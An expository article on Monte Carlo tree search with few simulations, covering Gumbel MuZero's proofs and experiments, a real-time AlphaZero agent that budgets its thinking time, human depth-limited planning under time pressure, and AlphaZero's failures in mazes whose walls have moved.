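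For the third step, Danihelka and colleagues replaced PUCT with a method called Sequential Halving. PUCT belongs to a family of rules that limit the total loss over all tries, which suits a gambler who pays for every pull of a slot machine. At the root of a search tree, however, simulating a bad move wastes only time, and the quality of the final choice is what matters.

With 200 simulations and 16 candidates, Sequential Halving runs four rounds of about 50 simulations each. The worse half of the candidates drops out after each round, so each candidate gets three simulations in the first round, six in the second, 12 in the third, and 25 in the last, when only two remain.

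Smaller budgets leave little or no room for halving. With 32 simulations in Go, the budget runs out while four candidates remain, each with four visits. With 16 or fewer, each candidate gets exactly one simulation, so the search looks only one move ahead and relies on a single network estimate of each one's value.

Sequential Halving also needs a total budget fixed in advance, because the budget determines the length of each round. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, de Vries and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with PUCT, which can stop at any time and return its current best action.

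### Why the choice improves on the prior

The proof of policy improvement is short. It starts from a default action, the one with the highest sum of noise and log prior, which the program would have played without searching.

1. The default is always among the candidates, since the candidates are the actions with the highest sums.
2. The final score adds an amount that grows with the action's value. Another candidate starts with a lower sum than the default, so it can win only if its value is higher.
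3. For every possible draw of the noise, the chosen action is therefore worth at least as much as the default.
4. The default is an exact draw from the prior, so its average value over all draws is the prior's average value. The chosen action's average value can't be lower.

This works for any number of simulations, including one, and for any scaling that makes higher values count for more. The final score has to reuse the noise used to pick the candidates. With fresh noise in the last step, the prior would count twice, once when picking the candidates and again when choosing between them. If all three actions in the example were worth the same, a search that redrew the noise would play action 1 about 55 percent of the time instead of 50 percent.

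The proof assumes the values are correct. If the value network overrates a candidate, the search still picks an action that looks at least as good as the default but may actually be worse.

A test on tic-tac-toe indicates how much this assumption matters. In *Agents Explore the Environment Beyond Good Actions to Improve Their Model*, Unverzagt (2023) trained a program that used Gumbel MuZero's search with 20 simulations per move. After 1,000 rounds of training, it still made about 340 bad decisions across all positions where the choice of move matters, counting each position once with search and once without. When Unverzagt had the program play more random moves early in its training games, the number fell to about 0.8.

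The search was the same in both cases. Without the random moves, the program rarely reached the positions that follow a mistake, so its value network had little data on them to learn from. Unverzagt found one such position where the network rated a losing move as good, but a single case can't show that the lack of data explains all the errors.

### Values for actions the search never tried

AlphaZero trains its prior on visit counts, which give an untried action a target of zero. Gumbel MuZero trains it on values:

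target(a) ∝ P(a) × exp(multiplier × Q(a))

The target uses the same multiplier as the final score, and this multiplier is 51 for a two-simulation search in Go. Hamrick and colleagues' modified MuZero used a target of the same form with a fixed multiplier of 10.

The formula needs a value for every action, but a two-simulation search finds at most two. Gumbel MuZero fills in the rest with an estimate of the prior's average value in the position, which gives a set of "completed" values. An action gains probability if it is better than average and loses it if it is worse, while the untried actions keep their proportions relative to each other. Danihelka and colleagues prove that this target is also a policy improvement if the values, including the average, are exact.

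The program doesn't have the exact average, so it combines the value network's estimate for the position with the values found by the search. After two simulations, the network's estimate gets a weight of one third, and the average value of the two tried actions, weighted by their priors, gets two thirds. In 9x9 Go, this mixture worked better than the network's estimate alone.

In the four-move position from the PUCT trace, the best move has a prior of 5 percent. Suppose a two-simulation search tries only the two most likely moves, and the best move isn't one of them. If the position's values are converted to the 0-to-1 scale and the value network's estimate is exact, the new target gives the best move a probability of 4.9 percent instead of zero.

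Completed values can also put a lot of probability on an action the search has not tried. In the three-action example, a search that tries actions 1 and 2 finds that both are worth 0, while the value network estimates the position at 0.2. The mixture gives action 3 a value of about 0.07, and the multiplier turns this small advantage into a target probability of 88 percent.

This is a reasonable training target, because if the average is 0.2 and two actions are worth 0, the third must be good. It also makes the next search likely to try action 3. But it would be a dangerous rule for playing moves, because the 0.2 might be wrong. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* therefore restricts its program to actions that the search has tried, and gives the example of games where one bad move loses at once. Gumbel MuZero has the same restriction, because it chooses its final move only from the candidates.

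### Proposing moves and choosing between them

With one simulation, the program has only one candidate and plays it whatever its value, so the action is an exact draw from the prior.

With two simulations, the prior and the noise together determine which two actions the search tries, and the value network largely determines which of them it plays.

The scaling constants determine how strongly the values count in that last step. Suppose one candidate has ten times the prior probability of the other, so their log priors differ by 2.30. Ignoring the noise, the less likely candidate is chosen in Go if its estimated value is higher by more than 2.30 / 51, or about 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the Atari scaling, its value must be higher by more than 0.45.

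The prior has less influence in Atari than the second figure suggests, because MuZero's rescaling can stretch even a tiny difference in value between two candidates to the full range. The better candidate then gains 5.1, enough to overturn a preference of about 160 to 1 in the prior.

In the four-move position, PUCT doesn't try the best move until simulation 94, while two simulations with Gumbel noise include it about 15 percent of the time. If the program always plays the better of its two candidates, it earns 0.556 on average, compared with 0.4975 for sampling a move from the prior and 0.50 for always playing the favourite.

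An agent running Gumbel MuZero with two simulations therefore relies on its cached value at least as much as on its cached policy. A single evaluation can correct the prior if the value network is accurate, or lead to a worse choice if it is inaccurate, for example because the environment has changed since training.

Suppose that in Go the move with the highest prior is worth 0.60, and the other candidate, with a tenth of that prior, is worth 0.55. If the network overrates the second move by 0.10, that move appears to lead by 0.05. This adds 2.55 to its score, which outweighs the first move's advantage of 2.30 from the prior, so the program plays the worse move.

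### Improvement compared with what?

The guarantee compares the search with a program that draws its moves at random from the prior. But a program that plays from the network alone usually takes the move with the highest prior, and in matches programs often turn the Gumbel noise off. Unverzagt shows that turning it off is equivalent to sharpening the prior until all its probability is on the highest-prior move. The proof still holds, but it then guarantees only that the search does at least as well as playing that move.

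The next table shows the difference for two simulations with the prior of 50, 30 and 20 percent, assuming the program always plays the better candidate.

| Values of the three actions | Favourite alone | Draw from the prior | Two simulations with noise | Two simulations without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.486 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.839 | 1 |

In the first row, turning off the noise brings back the original failure, because the candidates are again the two most likely actions. In the second row, the noise sometimes drops the most likely action from the candidates, and the search does worse than the network without search. Neither setting guarantees an improvement over both baselines.

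Whether it is better to play with or without the noise depends on the prior. A well-trained prior usually ranks a good move near the top, which favours playing without noise. In tic-tac-toe, the program trained with extra random moves made about half as many bad decisions when Unverzagt turned the noise off. But it made fewer than one on average either way, so there was little room to improve. Danihelka and colleagues turned the noise off in their Go evaluations and report that leaving it on was no worse. The noise is more useful during training, because it makes the program try different actions in different games.

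Without noise, two simulations compare the network's first and second choices. This could fix many of the newer Leela network's puzzle errors, but the program could never play the network's third choice.

### Learning Go from two simulations

Danihelka and colleagues trained MuZero and Gumbel MuZero on 9x9 Go with 2, 4, 16, 32 and 200 simulations per move. MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably even with two. Each setting had only two training runs, but that hardly matters for an effect as large as a failure to learn.

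Every agent had 800 simulations per move in the tests, so this result concerns only the training budget. The researchers also tested the Gumbel networks with fewer simulations per move, down to one, and found that this number mattered too.

For the first 30 moves of each training game, the program drew its move in proportion to visit counts, as AlphaZero does, instead of using the choice that the proof describes. With two simulations, each of the two candidates gets one visit, so the program chose between them with equal probability. On a small board, 30 moves can be a large part of the game. The network can still learn from these positions, because its training target uses the values that the search found, whichever move the program plays.

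MuZero's failure at 16 simulations is hard to reconcile with Ota and colleagues' finding that AlphaZero could learn 9x9 Go with only four. Their program searched with the true rules, while MuZero had to learn a model of the game while learning to play. This may explain part of the difference, but the experiments also used different networks and settings.

Danihelka and colleagues also tested parts of the new method separately in Go. They say that training the network simply to predict the chosen action would be enough for many purposes, although their main experiments used the target with completed values. With 200 simulations, keeping only four candidates slowed learning, presumably because this excluded good moves more often. Raising the constant in the final score above 50 made little difference, but lowering it had a larger effect.

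Shorter searches also made training faster. Training steps ran about 11 times as fast with 16 simulations as with 200, and 24 times as fast with four, provided the hardware for updating the network was fast enough.

The new search does not seem to weaken play when simulations are plentiful. With 400 simulations per move, Gumbel MuZero matched or exceeded MuZero in full-size Go, and Gumbel AlphaZero matched AlphaZero in chess.

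### Ms. Pac-Man and Beam Rider

In Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero failed to learn with four simulations or fewer, while Gumbel MuZero again learned reliably with two. These scores come from the last 200 training games, so the agents played with the same small number of simulations they trained with. The Atari result is therefore better evidence that an agent can play reasonably well with two simulations than the Go result is.

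When Danihelka and colleagues used 18 or fewer simulations, they tried a different action in each one. Sequential Halving therefore did not affect these results, which leaves the noise, the final score and the new training target to explain the gain.

The experiment in Beam Rider, a shooting game, tested how much the prior should count in the final choice. The agents had 18 simulations, enough to try every action once, so the prior did not affect which actions the search tried. It affected only the final score, where the researchers varied its weight by setting the scale s to values from 0.01 to 100.

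Agents with a large s did worse. At s = 100, the multiplier on the value is 5,100, so the agent in effect plays whichever action has the highest estimated value and ignores the prior. Hamrick and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they replaced MuZero's search with one that ignored the prior.

The screen in Beam Rider doesn't show everything that affects what happens next, so value estimates based on it are unreliable. The prior reflects many earlier games and can keep one bad estimate from deciding the move. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect on acting, though, because s also changes the training target. A large s pushes the network to learn almost entirely from the highest estimate, even when that estimate is wrong.

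### How much strength do the missing simulations cost?

Danihelka and colleagues compared the two programs at equal numbers of simulations. *MiniZero* instead compared Gumbel programs trained with 2 or 16 simulations per move to ordinary AlphaZero and MuZero trained with 200. In 9x9 Go and Othello, each program trained on 600,000 self-play games and then played test games with 400 simulations per move.

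In Go, both programs trained with 200 simulations were stronger than all the Gumbel programs. Gumbel AlphaZero trained with two simulations improved slowly but eventually caught up with the version trained with 16. Gumbel MuZero trained with two simulations was the weakest of the six programs.

One explanation in *MiniZero* is that two simulations per move are too few to learn a good model of Go. The gap between the two Gumbel programs fits this explanation, since Gumbel AlphaZero is given the rules and doesn't need to learn a model. The gap is also consistent with the finding that Gumbel MuZero learns from two simulations, because a program can learn reliably and still end up weaker than others. Ordinary MuZero might have done even worse with two simulations, but *MiniZero* did not test that.

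Two simulations did better in Othello, where they matched or slightly outperformed 16. Othello often has fewer legal moves than Go, so two candidates cover a larger share of them.

These comparisons gave every program the same number of games, although a game with two simulations per move takes much less time to generate. *MiniZero* gave three Othello programs equal training time. Gumbel AlphaZero with two simulations completed 4,860 rounds of training, while ordinary AlphaZero with 200 simulations completed 300 rounds. These two reached similar strength, and the version with 16 simulations was slightly weaker than both, so strength did not consistently rise or fall with the number of simulations.

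The rising schedule of simulations that *MiniZero* tried in Atari worked better in both board games. It produced stronger programs there than a constant budget of 16 with the same total number of simulations, although they were behind for most of training and took the lead only near the end. In Othello, Gumbel AlphaZero gained 276 Elo points in the last sixth of training, when its budget rose above 16. The rising schedule may do better because early searches rely on a value network that has learned very little, so extra simulations at that stage are mostly wasted.

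On 57 Atari games, MuZero with 50 simulations averaged 485 percent of a human player's score. Gumbel MuZero averaged 396 percent with 18 simulations and 341 percent with two. The gap between the agents varied widely by game. In Centipede, the score fell from 49,823 with 50 simulations to 9,947 with two, while in Boxing all three agents scored between 98 and 99.

In Phoenix, another shooting game, the agent with two simulations scored 20,722, while MuZero with 50 scored 3,837. MuZero had learned to stay at the left edge of the screen, where the boss's bullets couldn't reach it, so it survived for a long time without scoring much. The agent with two simulations kept wandering towards the boss and learned to defeat it.

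The noise alone doesn't explain this, because Gumbel MuZero with 50 simulations did not do better than MuZero in Phoenix. The longer search seems to have avoided danger so well that the agent never found the more rewarding strategy. But in Video Pinball, Gumbel MuZero scored about the same with 50 simulations as with two, and it beat MuZero when both used 50, so the Gumbel method probably explains the better score there.

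### The same network with different searches

All the comparisons so far changed how the network learned. In *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026) tested whether the Gumbel search also plays better with a given network. They ran several searches on one trained network per game, for 9x9 Go and chess, with 8, 24, 64, 128 and 256 simulations per move.

PUCT was the weakest search in almost every setting. This is the most direct evidence that the Gumbel search chooses better actions with few simulations, since both searches used the same prior and value network.

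The noise was off in these games, so with eight simulations the Gumbel search took the four moves with the highest priors. It tried each once and used the remaining four simulations on the better two. It could not choose a move that the network ranked fifth or lower. PUCT has no fixed list, but with eight simulations it would rarely reach such a move either. The advantage must therefore come from how the Gumbel search compared the most likely moves, not from finding unlikely ones.

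Some details of the test may have favoured the Gumbel search. The networks had learned from Gumbel training targets rather than visit counts, and each search used the same settings at every budget. The settings listed for PUCT also include the usual 25 percent random noise at the root, which would have weakened its play if the noise was on during the games. The smallest budget was eight simulations, so the results don't cover searches with two or three.

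Oren and colleagues also tested a version of the Gumbel search that multiplies each action's value by a number based on that action's own visit count, so an estimate from one visit counts for less than one from twenty. The standard version multiplies every action's value by the same number, which depends on the visit count of the most visited action. The new version matched or beat the standard one at most simulation budgets, but not at 8 and 24. They had tuned the new version at 64 simulations, and they caution against concluding from the small budgets that either version is better.

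The new version did much better when the network had an additional output that estimates the value of every action without a simulation. The search can then give each untried action its own value instead of giving them all the same average. PUCT also improved with this output, but the new version was the strongest search at every budget in both games, including eight simulations.

The standard Gumbel search, however, learned less well with the extra output. In 9x9 Go with 64 simulations per move, the new version finished training 108 Elo points above the standard one without the extra output, and 277 points above it when both had the output, averaged over five training runs.

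A likely reason is that separate estimates for every action contain larger errors than one average for the position. Oren and colleagues checked this on 8,192 Go positions by comparing the network's estimates with those it made one move later. The errors varied more for single actions than for whole positions, and most for the actions searched least during training. The standard search treats all these estimates as equally reliable, while the new search gives less weight to the values of actions with few visits.

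## Running out of time: a real-time AlphaZero agent and people under time pressure

In all the experiments so far, the game waited while the program searched, and a small budget only meant that the search stopped early. In a game that keeps moving, a ghost may catch the program's Pac-Man before a long search has found a good move. The program also has to do something while it is still searching.

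*Finding the Time to Think* presents an AlphaZero agent for games of this kind. The policy network plays by itself until the search finishes, and a small extra network decides how long each search should take.

### Acting while the search runs

The agent plays Pac-Man, Snake and a version of Tetris in which the piece falls one row per frame. At nine frames per second, a frame lasts 111 milliseconds, which is about enough for 32 simulations on an Nvidia H100, a processor used for AI. Running the policy network once takes about 2 milliseconds.

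Before each search, the extra network, called the gate, picks a length of one to four frames. If it picks four, the agent does the following:

1. It starts a search of 128 simulations, spread over the four frames.
2. In each of the first three frames, it takes the action with the highest prior, which the policy network computes afresh from the current frame.
3. In the fourth frame, it takes the action that the search has found. The gate then picks again.

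The search has to find an action for a position the game hasn't reached yet, so it first plays the three network actions forward in its simulator and then looks for the best action from there. This requires an accurate simulator, and the researchers leave a version with a learned model, like MuZero's, to future work.

In the one-frame setting, called "react", the agent still runs 32 simulations before every action, so this isn't network-only play. The network acts alone only in the waiting frames, so a longer search leaves more of the game to the policy prior. The network alone takes none of the actions with one-frame searches, half with two-frame searches and three quarters with four-frame searches. The agent averages 32 simulations per frame in every case, so the gate only determines whether the agent spreads them evenly or saves them up for fewer actions.

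The researchers first trained the AlphaZero networks, using the Gumbel search for these three games, and froze them. They then trained the gate, using the game's score as its reward. Deciding how long to think also takes time, but one run of the gate takes far less than a search.

### Scores with and without the gate

The researchers compared the gate with agents that always searched for the same length of time. The table also includes Speed Hex and Speed Go, two board games played with a clock and scored from 0 to 1.

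| Game | Best fixed budget | Its score | Score with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 96 simulations over three frames | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris | 96 simulations over three frames | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake | 32 simulations in every frame | 14.91 | 16.54 |
| Speed Hex | 128 simulations per move | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go | 64 simulations per move | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The gate raised the score by 65 percent in Tetris and by about 10 percent in Pac-Man and Snake. The two smaller gains are less certain than they look in the table. In a separate test, the researchers blanked out the gate's inputs one at a time. With all its inputs intact, the gate scored only 2,246 in Pac-Man and 15.18 in Snake, slightly above the best fixed budgets. Blanking out its view of the game raised the Pac-Man score to 2,379, so differences of this size may be partly chance. The Tetris gain is much better supported,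 because the gate scored 44.0 in the same test and at least 33 with any single input missing.

The Tetris gain came almost entirely from better timing of the searches. The gate's average search lasted between 2.66 and 2.98 frames, depending on the piece type, so the network acted alone in 62 to 66 percent of frames. With a fixed budget of three frames, it acts alone in 67 percent. The two agents therefore relied on the policy prior about equally often, and they did the same amount of computation. The gate never used a three-frame search, although three frames was the best fixed setting.

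One of the gate's inputs is the value network's estimate of the current position. Blanking out this estimate made no difference in Tetris and little in the other two games, so the gate's decision about when to think seems to depend mostly on the position itself and on other features inside the AlphaZero network.

### When the gate reacts and when it plans

In Tetris, the gate picks one-frame searches almost only when the board is nearly empty, with about 5 percent of the squares filled. Almost any placement is acceptable then. On crowded boards, with 25 to 32 percent of the squares filled, it picks two- or four-frame searches.

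In Snake, the gate similarly picks mostly one-frame searches while the board is open, and picks three-frame searches more often when the snake's body blocks many of the remaining routes. Three-frame searches normally make up 3.2 percent of its choices, but 13.5 percent just after the snake has eaten and grown longer.

In Pac-Man the gate picks one frame when a ghost is close, two when it is at a middling distance and four when it is far away. This makes sense because one-frame searches, though short, check every move. A four-frame search would leave the network to make three unchecked moves in a row, and with a ghost nearby any of them could be fatal. One of the paper's captions describes longer searches as a response to danger in all three games, but the text reports the opposite for Pac-Man.

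So in Pac-Man, the gate leaves decisions to the policy prior when mistakes do little harm. In Tetris, it leaves more frames to the prior when the board is crowded, which looks riskier. This is possibly because a piece takes many frames to fall, so a later action can often undo a poor sideways move, but not the final placement.

### The cost of letting the network act alone

Another test gives a rough idea of how much the waiting frames hurt performance. The researchers gave the agents up to 128 simulations for each searched action, whatever the delay. With a one-frame delay, this agent searches before every action, using four times the simulations that the real-time game allows. With a four-frame delay, it searches for only one action in four, and the other three come from the network.

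In Tetris, the network later used with the gate scored 61.8 with a one-frame delay and 85.0, 73.2 and 69.0 with delays of two, three and four frames. Replacing three quarters of the searched actions with the network's own didn't lower the score. In Pac-Man, the score was 3,235 with no waiting frames, 925 with two and 2,579 with three, which was the highest score with any waiting frames. These results suggest that unchecked actions can lower the score in Pac-Man, but the scores are too erratic to tell by how much, and the paper gives no margins of error for them.

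The policy network's quality matters more than usual in this setup because its actions also determine which position the search has to deal with. The researchers therefore compared networks trained with different delays. They chose the one trained with no delay for Pac-Man and Tetris, and the one trained with a three-frame delay for Snake.

The agent also ran in real time, with the game on one processor and the search on another. On the H100, scores stayed close to those in simulation, and only 0.014 percent of Tetris searches finished late. On the A40, an older processor, more than half of the Tetris searches missed their deadline at 12 frames per second. On the A100, a processor between the two, 30 percent of Pac-Man searches were late at that frame rate, but the score fell only gradually. The paper doesn't specify what the agent does after a missed deadline. Since the game's processor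 keeps executing network actions until a search result arrives, the policy network presumably continues to choose the actions.

### What happens when the clock is spent

Speed Hex and Speed Go work differently because the board doesn't change while a player thinks. In Hex, two players place stones and try to connect opposite sides of the board. Each simulation uses one tick of the player's clock. The gate chooses between 2, 8, 32 and 128 simulations per move in Hex, and between 16, 32, 64 and 96 in Go. The results are averages over five clocks, from 300 to 4,100 ticks for the whole game.

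With 300 ticks, a Hex player that always uses 128 simulations runs out on its third move. One that always uses two could play 150 moves, more than the 121 cells on the board. In Go, even always using the shortest search allows only 18 moves. The gate learned to choose mostly the shortest search with 300 ticks and to mix long and short searches with 4,100.

When a player's clock runs out, the game continues, with what the paper calls the "reflex policy" taking over for that player. The paper is unclear about what this policy is. In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, it is the policy network without search. For the speed games, the paper defines it as doing nothing. That makes sense while a player is thinking, but the paper uses the same name for the policy that takes over when the clock runs out. The appendices don't name any other fallback.

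The fallback was more likely the policy network. A Hex player who stops placing stones can't complete a connection, so running out of time would usually be as bad as losing at once. In the main test, searching heavily helped even though it used up the clock, which suggests that the fallback could still play reasonable moves. The researchers separately tested a stricter rule that made running out of time an immediate loss, and they report that long searches then often hurt. They also had a policy-only player available, since they used one as an opponent in the stricter test.

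If this reading is right, a player in the speed games can spend its whole clock on the opening and play the rest of the game from the policy prior. The gate's advantage over fixed budgets then comes from selecting which moves to leave to the prior.

The stricter test also shows how little a very small search can add. Against the agent with the gate, the policy network alone scored 4.8 percent, and a player with two simulations per move scored 9.7 percent. By the standard Elo formula, the two simulations added about 130 points. In Hex matches between fixed budgets, a player with 8 simulations per move scored 55 percent against one with 2, and a player with 128 scored 69 percent against one with 32. Most of the gain from search came at the larger budgets, as expected on a board with up to 121 legal moves.

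### People who plan a few steps and then rely on habit

Psychologists distinguish between goal-directed decisions, in which a person thinks through the consequences of each choice, and habitual ones, which rely on how well each choice has worked out before. Many experiments have treated these as two systems that compete for control. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum* (Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues, 2016) proposed that people combine them within a single decision. In this strategy, called "plan-until-habit", people plan as many steps ahead as they can and use a cached value for everything after that.

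For a plan of k steps, the value of a choice is:

value = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏ × Q_habit(s′, a′)

The r terms are the rewards the person foresees in the first k steps. The factor γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The last term is the cached value of the best action a′ in s′, the situation where the plan stops. When k is 0, only the cached value is left, and the person acts purely from habit. When k is large enough, the plan covers everything that matters and the cached value drops out.

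Cached values come from experience. After each action, the person moves the cached value part of the way towards the result:

new Q_habit = old Q_habit + α × (result − old Q_habit)

Here α is the learning rate, and the result is the reward just received plus the discounted cached value of the best next action.

### A task with three stages

Telling the strategies apart required a task long enough for a person to stop planning halfway. Each trial began with a choice between two images. Each image led to one of two middle states 70 percent of the time and to the other 30 percent of the time. A second choice then led to one of four final states, again with a common outcome (70 percent) and a rare one (30 percent). Only one final state held a reward at any time. The reward stayed there for about five trials and then moved to another final state.

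Thirty students in London took part. Half had two seconds to respond at each stage, and the other half had 700 milliseconds.

The researchers looked at whether people repeated their first choice after a trial that had earned a reward. The three strategies predict different patterns:

| Transitions in the last trial | Full planning | One step, then cached value | Habit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, then common | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
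| Common, then rare | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare, then common | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Rare, then rare | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

In the second row, a person picks image A, reaches middle state X as usual, and then reaches the final state with the reward through a rare transition. That final state is easier to reach from the other middle state, Y.

The chance of reaching the reward is 30 percent from X and 70 percent from Y. Image A leads to X 70 percent of the time and to Y otherwise, so it is worth 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Image B has the opposite odds, so it is worth 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58, and a full planner switches to it.

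Someone who plans one step knows only that being in X was just followed by a reward. Suppose the cached values of X and Y were both 0.2 before the trial and the learning rate is 0.55, the average the researchers estimated for the hurried group. If the reward of 1 counts in full, X's value rises to 0.2 + 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.64. Without discounting, image A is now worth 0.7 × 0.64 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.51 and B is worth 0.33. The person picks A again, because the cached value doesn't include the fact that the reward came from a rare transition.

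### How time pressure changed the choices

Both groups showed clear signs of full planning, but these were stronger in the group with two seconds (P = 0.011 after rewarded trials and 0.027 after unrewarded ones). Signs of planning one step and then using cached values were stronger in the hurried group after rewarded trials (P = 0.034), but did not differ between the groups after unrewarded ones (P = 0.9).

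The researchers then fitted mixtures of the strategies to each group's choices. In both groups, the best mixture for the first choice combined full planning with plan-until-habit and gave no weight to pure habit. Plan-until-habit had more weight in the hurried group (P < 0.01). Only one step remained at the second choice, so the alternatives were planning and pure habit. Habit had an average weight of 0.59 in the hurried group and 0.37 in the other.

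Time pressure therefore made planning shallower on average, but the hurried group still planned. The experiment measures how much each person's choices resemble those of a two-step planner and a one-step planner, not how many steps each person planned.

Keramati and colleagues also considered whether people might stop planning after one step without using a cached value. People who did this would have no reason to prefer either image, because the first stage of the task never gives a reward. The participants did have systematic preferences, so they must have used some estimate of the later stages' value.

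The evidence is suggestive but not strong, with only 15 people per group. The paper predicted that the hurried group would show a stronger cached-value pattern. If the test was one-sided to match that prediction, the two-sided P-value would be about 0.07 instead of 0.034. The hurried group also did 500 trials, compared with 350 for the other group, because hurried trials took less time. The extra practice alone could have strengthened habits, and the extra data made any pattern easier to detect.

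### Later studies of hurried planning

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the three-stage experiment, but later studies have tested parts of the idea. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied a version of four-in-a-row, a game that requires more planning than most laboratory tasks. When they varied the time limit per move, the estimated planning depth varied with it. This supports the claim that time pressure makes plans shallower, but depth alone doesn't show what people rely on where the plan ends.

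People can also adjust their planning depth when they have no useful habits. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025), participants solved problems on fully visible maps and never saw the same map twice. They seemed to plan more deeply for some maps than for others. Cached values are unlikely to explain this, since participants would have needed a lot of practice on each map to learn them.

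Less planning doesn't always lead to worse results. In a route-planning experiment, *How much time to figure out how to get where?* (2025), people spent about ten seconds planning per trial. When the instructions conveyed urgency, they planned for less time, but their routes did not get longer. On easy problems, further planning may add little, as with long searches in some Atari games.

The gate also has a human parallel. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) found that players think longer in positions where more thought is more likely to help, and that stronger players do this more consistently. The model in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (2019), a follow-up by Keramati's group, extends a plan only while the expected improvement in the decision is worth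 the time, and it stops earlier when its cached values are more accurate.

### Which of the two resembles a tree search cut short?

The human model is the closer match. When AlphaZero stops after a few simulations, its value network estimates what would follow the last positions it reached, just as Q_habit estimates what would follow the end of a person's plan. Planning one step and then using a cached value is almost what the value-only chess player did when it evaluated the position after each legal move.

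In its waiting frames, the real-time agent is designed to act on the policy network alone, with no search and no use of the value network. Play in the speed games works the same way if the policy network takes over when the clock runs out. This differs from a truncated search, which can still reject the policy network's highest-rated action after one bad evaluation.

Unlike AlphaZero's search, the human model has no policy prior. It evaluates every choice at every step until the plan ends, while a short PUCT search may spend all its simulations on one or two favoured moves. A person who used only the model's cached values could still find a good choice that a policy prior would rank low, if that choice had a high cached value.

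People and AlphaZero also differ in what they rely on when there is no time to plan. A person would use cached *values*, while AlphaZero falls back on its cached *policy*.

Human habits may also include something like a policy prior. In *How Habit Learning Guides Planning*, Mittenbühler, Durach and colleagues propose that habits help decide which possible futures a person considers. This is much like the prior's role in PUCT.

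Other habits are closer to the real-time agent's reflex. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026), participants learned a fixed sequence of actions and then had 600 milliseconds to respond, sometimes when the sequence conflicted with their goal. The habit's influence grew with repetition, but at least half the participants seemed to adjust that influence depending on whether the habit served their goal. The real-time agent can't make that adjustment within a waiting frame. Its gate can only pick a shorter search next time, so that the network acts alone less often.

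People also keep updating their cached values while they act. At a learning rate of 0.55, a single result moves a cached value more than halfway towards that result, so a few trials can correct the value after the reward has moved. The researchers froze the real-time agent's network before play began, so its priors and value estimates stay the same even when they are repeatedly wrong.

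## AlphaZero in a maze whose walls have moved

A frozen network does little harm while the environment stays as it was in training. The policy prior and a fresh search then usually pick the same action, so the agent's behaviour doesn't show which of them produced it. They pick different actions when something in the environment changes after training. If the agent then keeps choosing actions that suit only the old environment, the cause is probably a stale estimate, one that was right in training but is wrong now.

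Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, ran this test in small mazes.

### Moving the gaps

Each maze is an 8-by-8 grid with the start in the top left corner and the goal in the bottom right. Two horizontal walls cross the grid, each with one gap. In the left-right maze, the upper gap is on the left and the lower gap is on the right. The right-left maze swaps them, so the agent has to cross the grid to the right, then to the left, then to the right again. An agent that walks into a wall stays where it is and receives no penalty.

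An agent that reaches the goal after t steps scores 0.95ᵗ, and one that fails to reach it within 100 steps scores 0. If the gaps are at the very ends of the walls, the shortest route takes 14 steps in the left-right maze and 28 in the right-left maze, so the best possible scores would be about 0.49 and 0.24.

The researchers trained ten networks on each of these two mazes with 64 simulations per move. They then froze the networks, moved one or both gaps, and ran every network with ten evaluation seeds at several acting budgets. The search used a correct model of the new maze, but the networks had been trained only on the original one.

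The network's only input is the agent's coordinates, so its prior and value for each square stay the same when the gaps in the walls move. This isolates the effect of stale estimates, but it is a harsh test. A network that received a picture of the maze and had trained on many layouts might adjust at once, although the agents that Hamrick and colleagues trained on up to 100 Minipacman mazes still did poorly on a new type of maze.

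When both gaps had moved, standard AlphaZero did badly, and its score hardly rose with larger budgets. *Change of Plans! Adaptive AlphaZero Planning Methods for Novel Test Environments* (Tamassia, 2025), a master's thesis with closely related experiments, reports that standard AlphaZero scored zero when it was trained on the left-right maze and tested on the right-left one.

The policy prior still favors the old route, which could explain the failures. Tamassia and Böhmer therefore tested a version that ignores the prior and selects moves with UCT, an older search rule. This helped in some mazes where only one gap had moved, but scores stayed far below those of the same networks with a better search. Ignoring the prior did not solve the problem when both gaps had moved.

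Two details of the set-up also suggest that the prior was not the main cause. The best exploration constants found by tuning the standard program were 0 and 0.1, and at 0 the prior has no weight in the PUCT score. The program also tries every action in a position once before it explores any of them further, so the right move always gets tried at the root, unlike move 4 in the PUCT trace. The more likely cause is the value network, which still gives high values to the squares near the old gap.

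The policy and value outputs can be wrong independently, so experimenters have to remove each one separately to find out which is wrong. In early runs, Tamassia removed both by using a plain tree search that plays random moves instead of using a network. It remained far from optimal in most layouts, even with large budgets, because the only reward is at the end of a long route and random moves rarely reach it.

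### How slowly a closed door loses its value

Suppose the agent stands in front of a gap that has closed. The network still gives this square a value of 0.60, because the goal used to be ten steps away. If the search simulates a step into the wall, the agent stays on the same square, and the network returns 0.60 again. The search discounts this by one step, to 0.57. Nothing else lowers the estimate, because hitting the wall carries no penalty.

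The table shows what happens if every simulation adds one more bump to the same line.

| Bumps in a row | Value from the latest simulation | Average over all simulations so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| 32 | 0.12 | 0.29 |

Suppose the new gap is seven squares away along the wall. The network gives each square along the way a lower value than the one before, because each is a step farther from the old gap. The square in front of the new gap gets 0.60 × 0.95⁷, or 0.42. The seven steps needed to get there reduce this to 0.29. The average value for bumping into the closed gap doesn't fall below 0.29 until the thirty-second bump.

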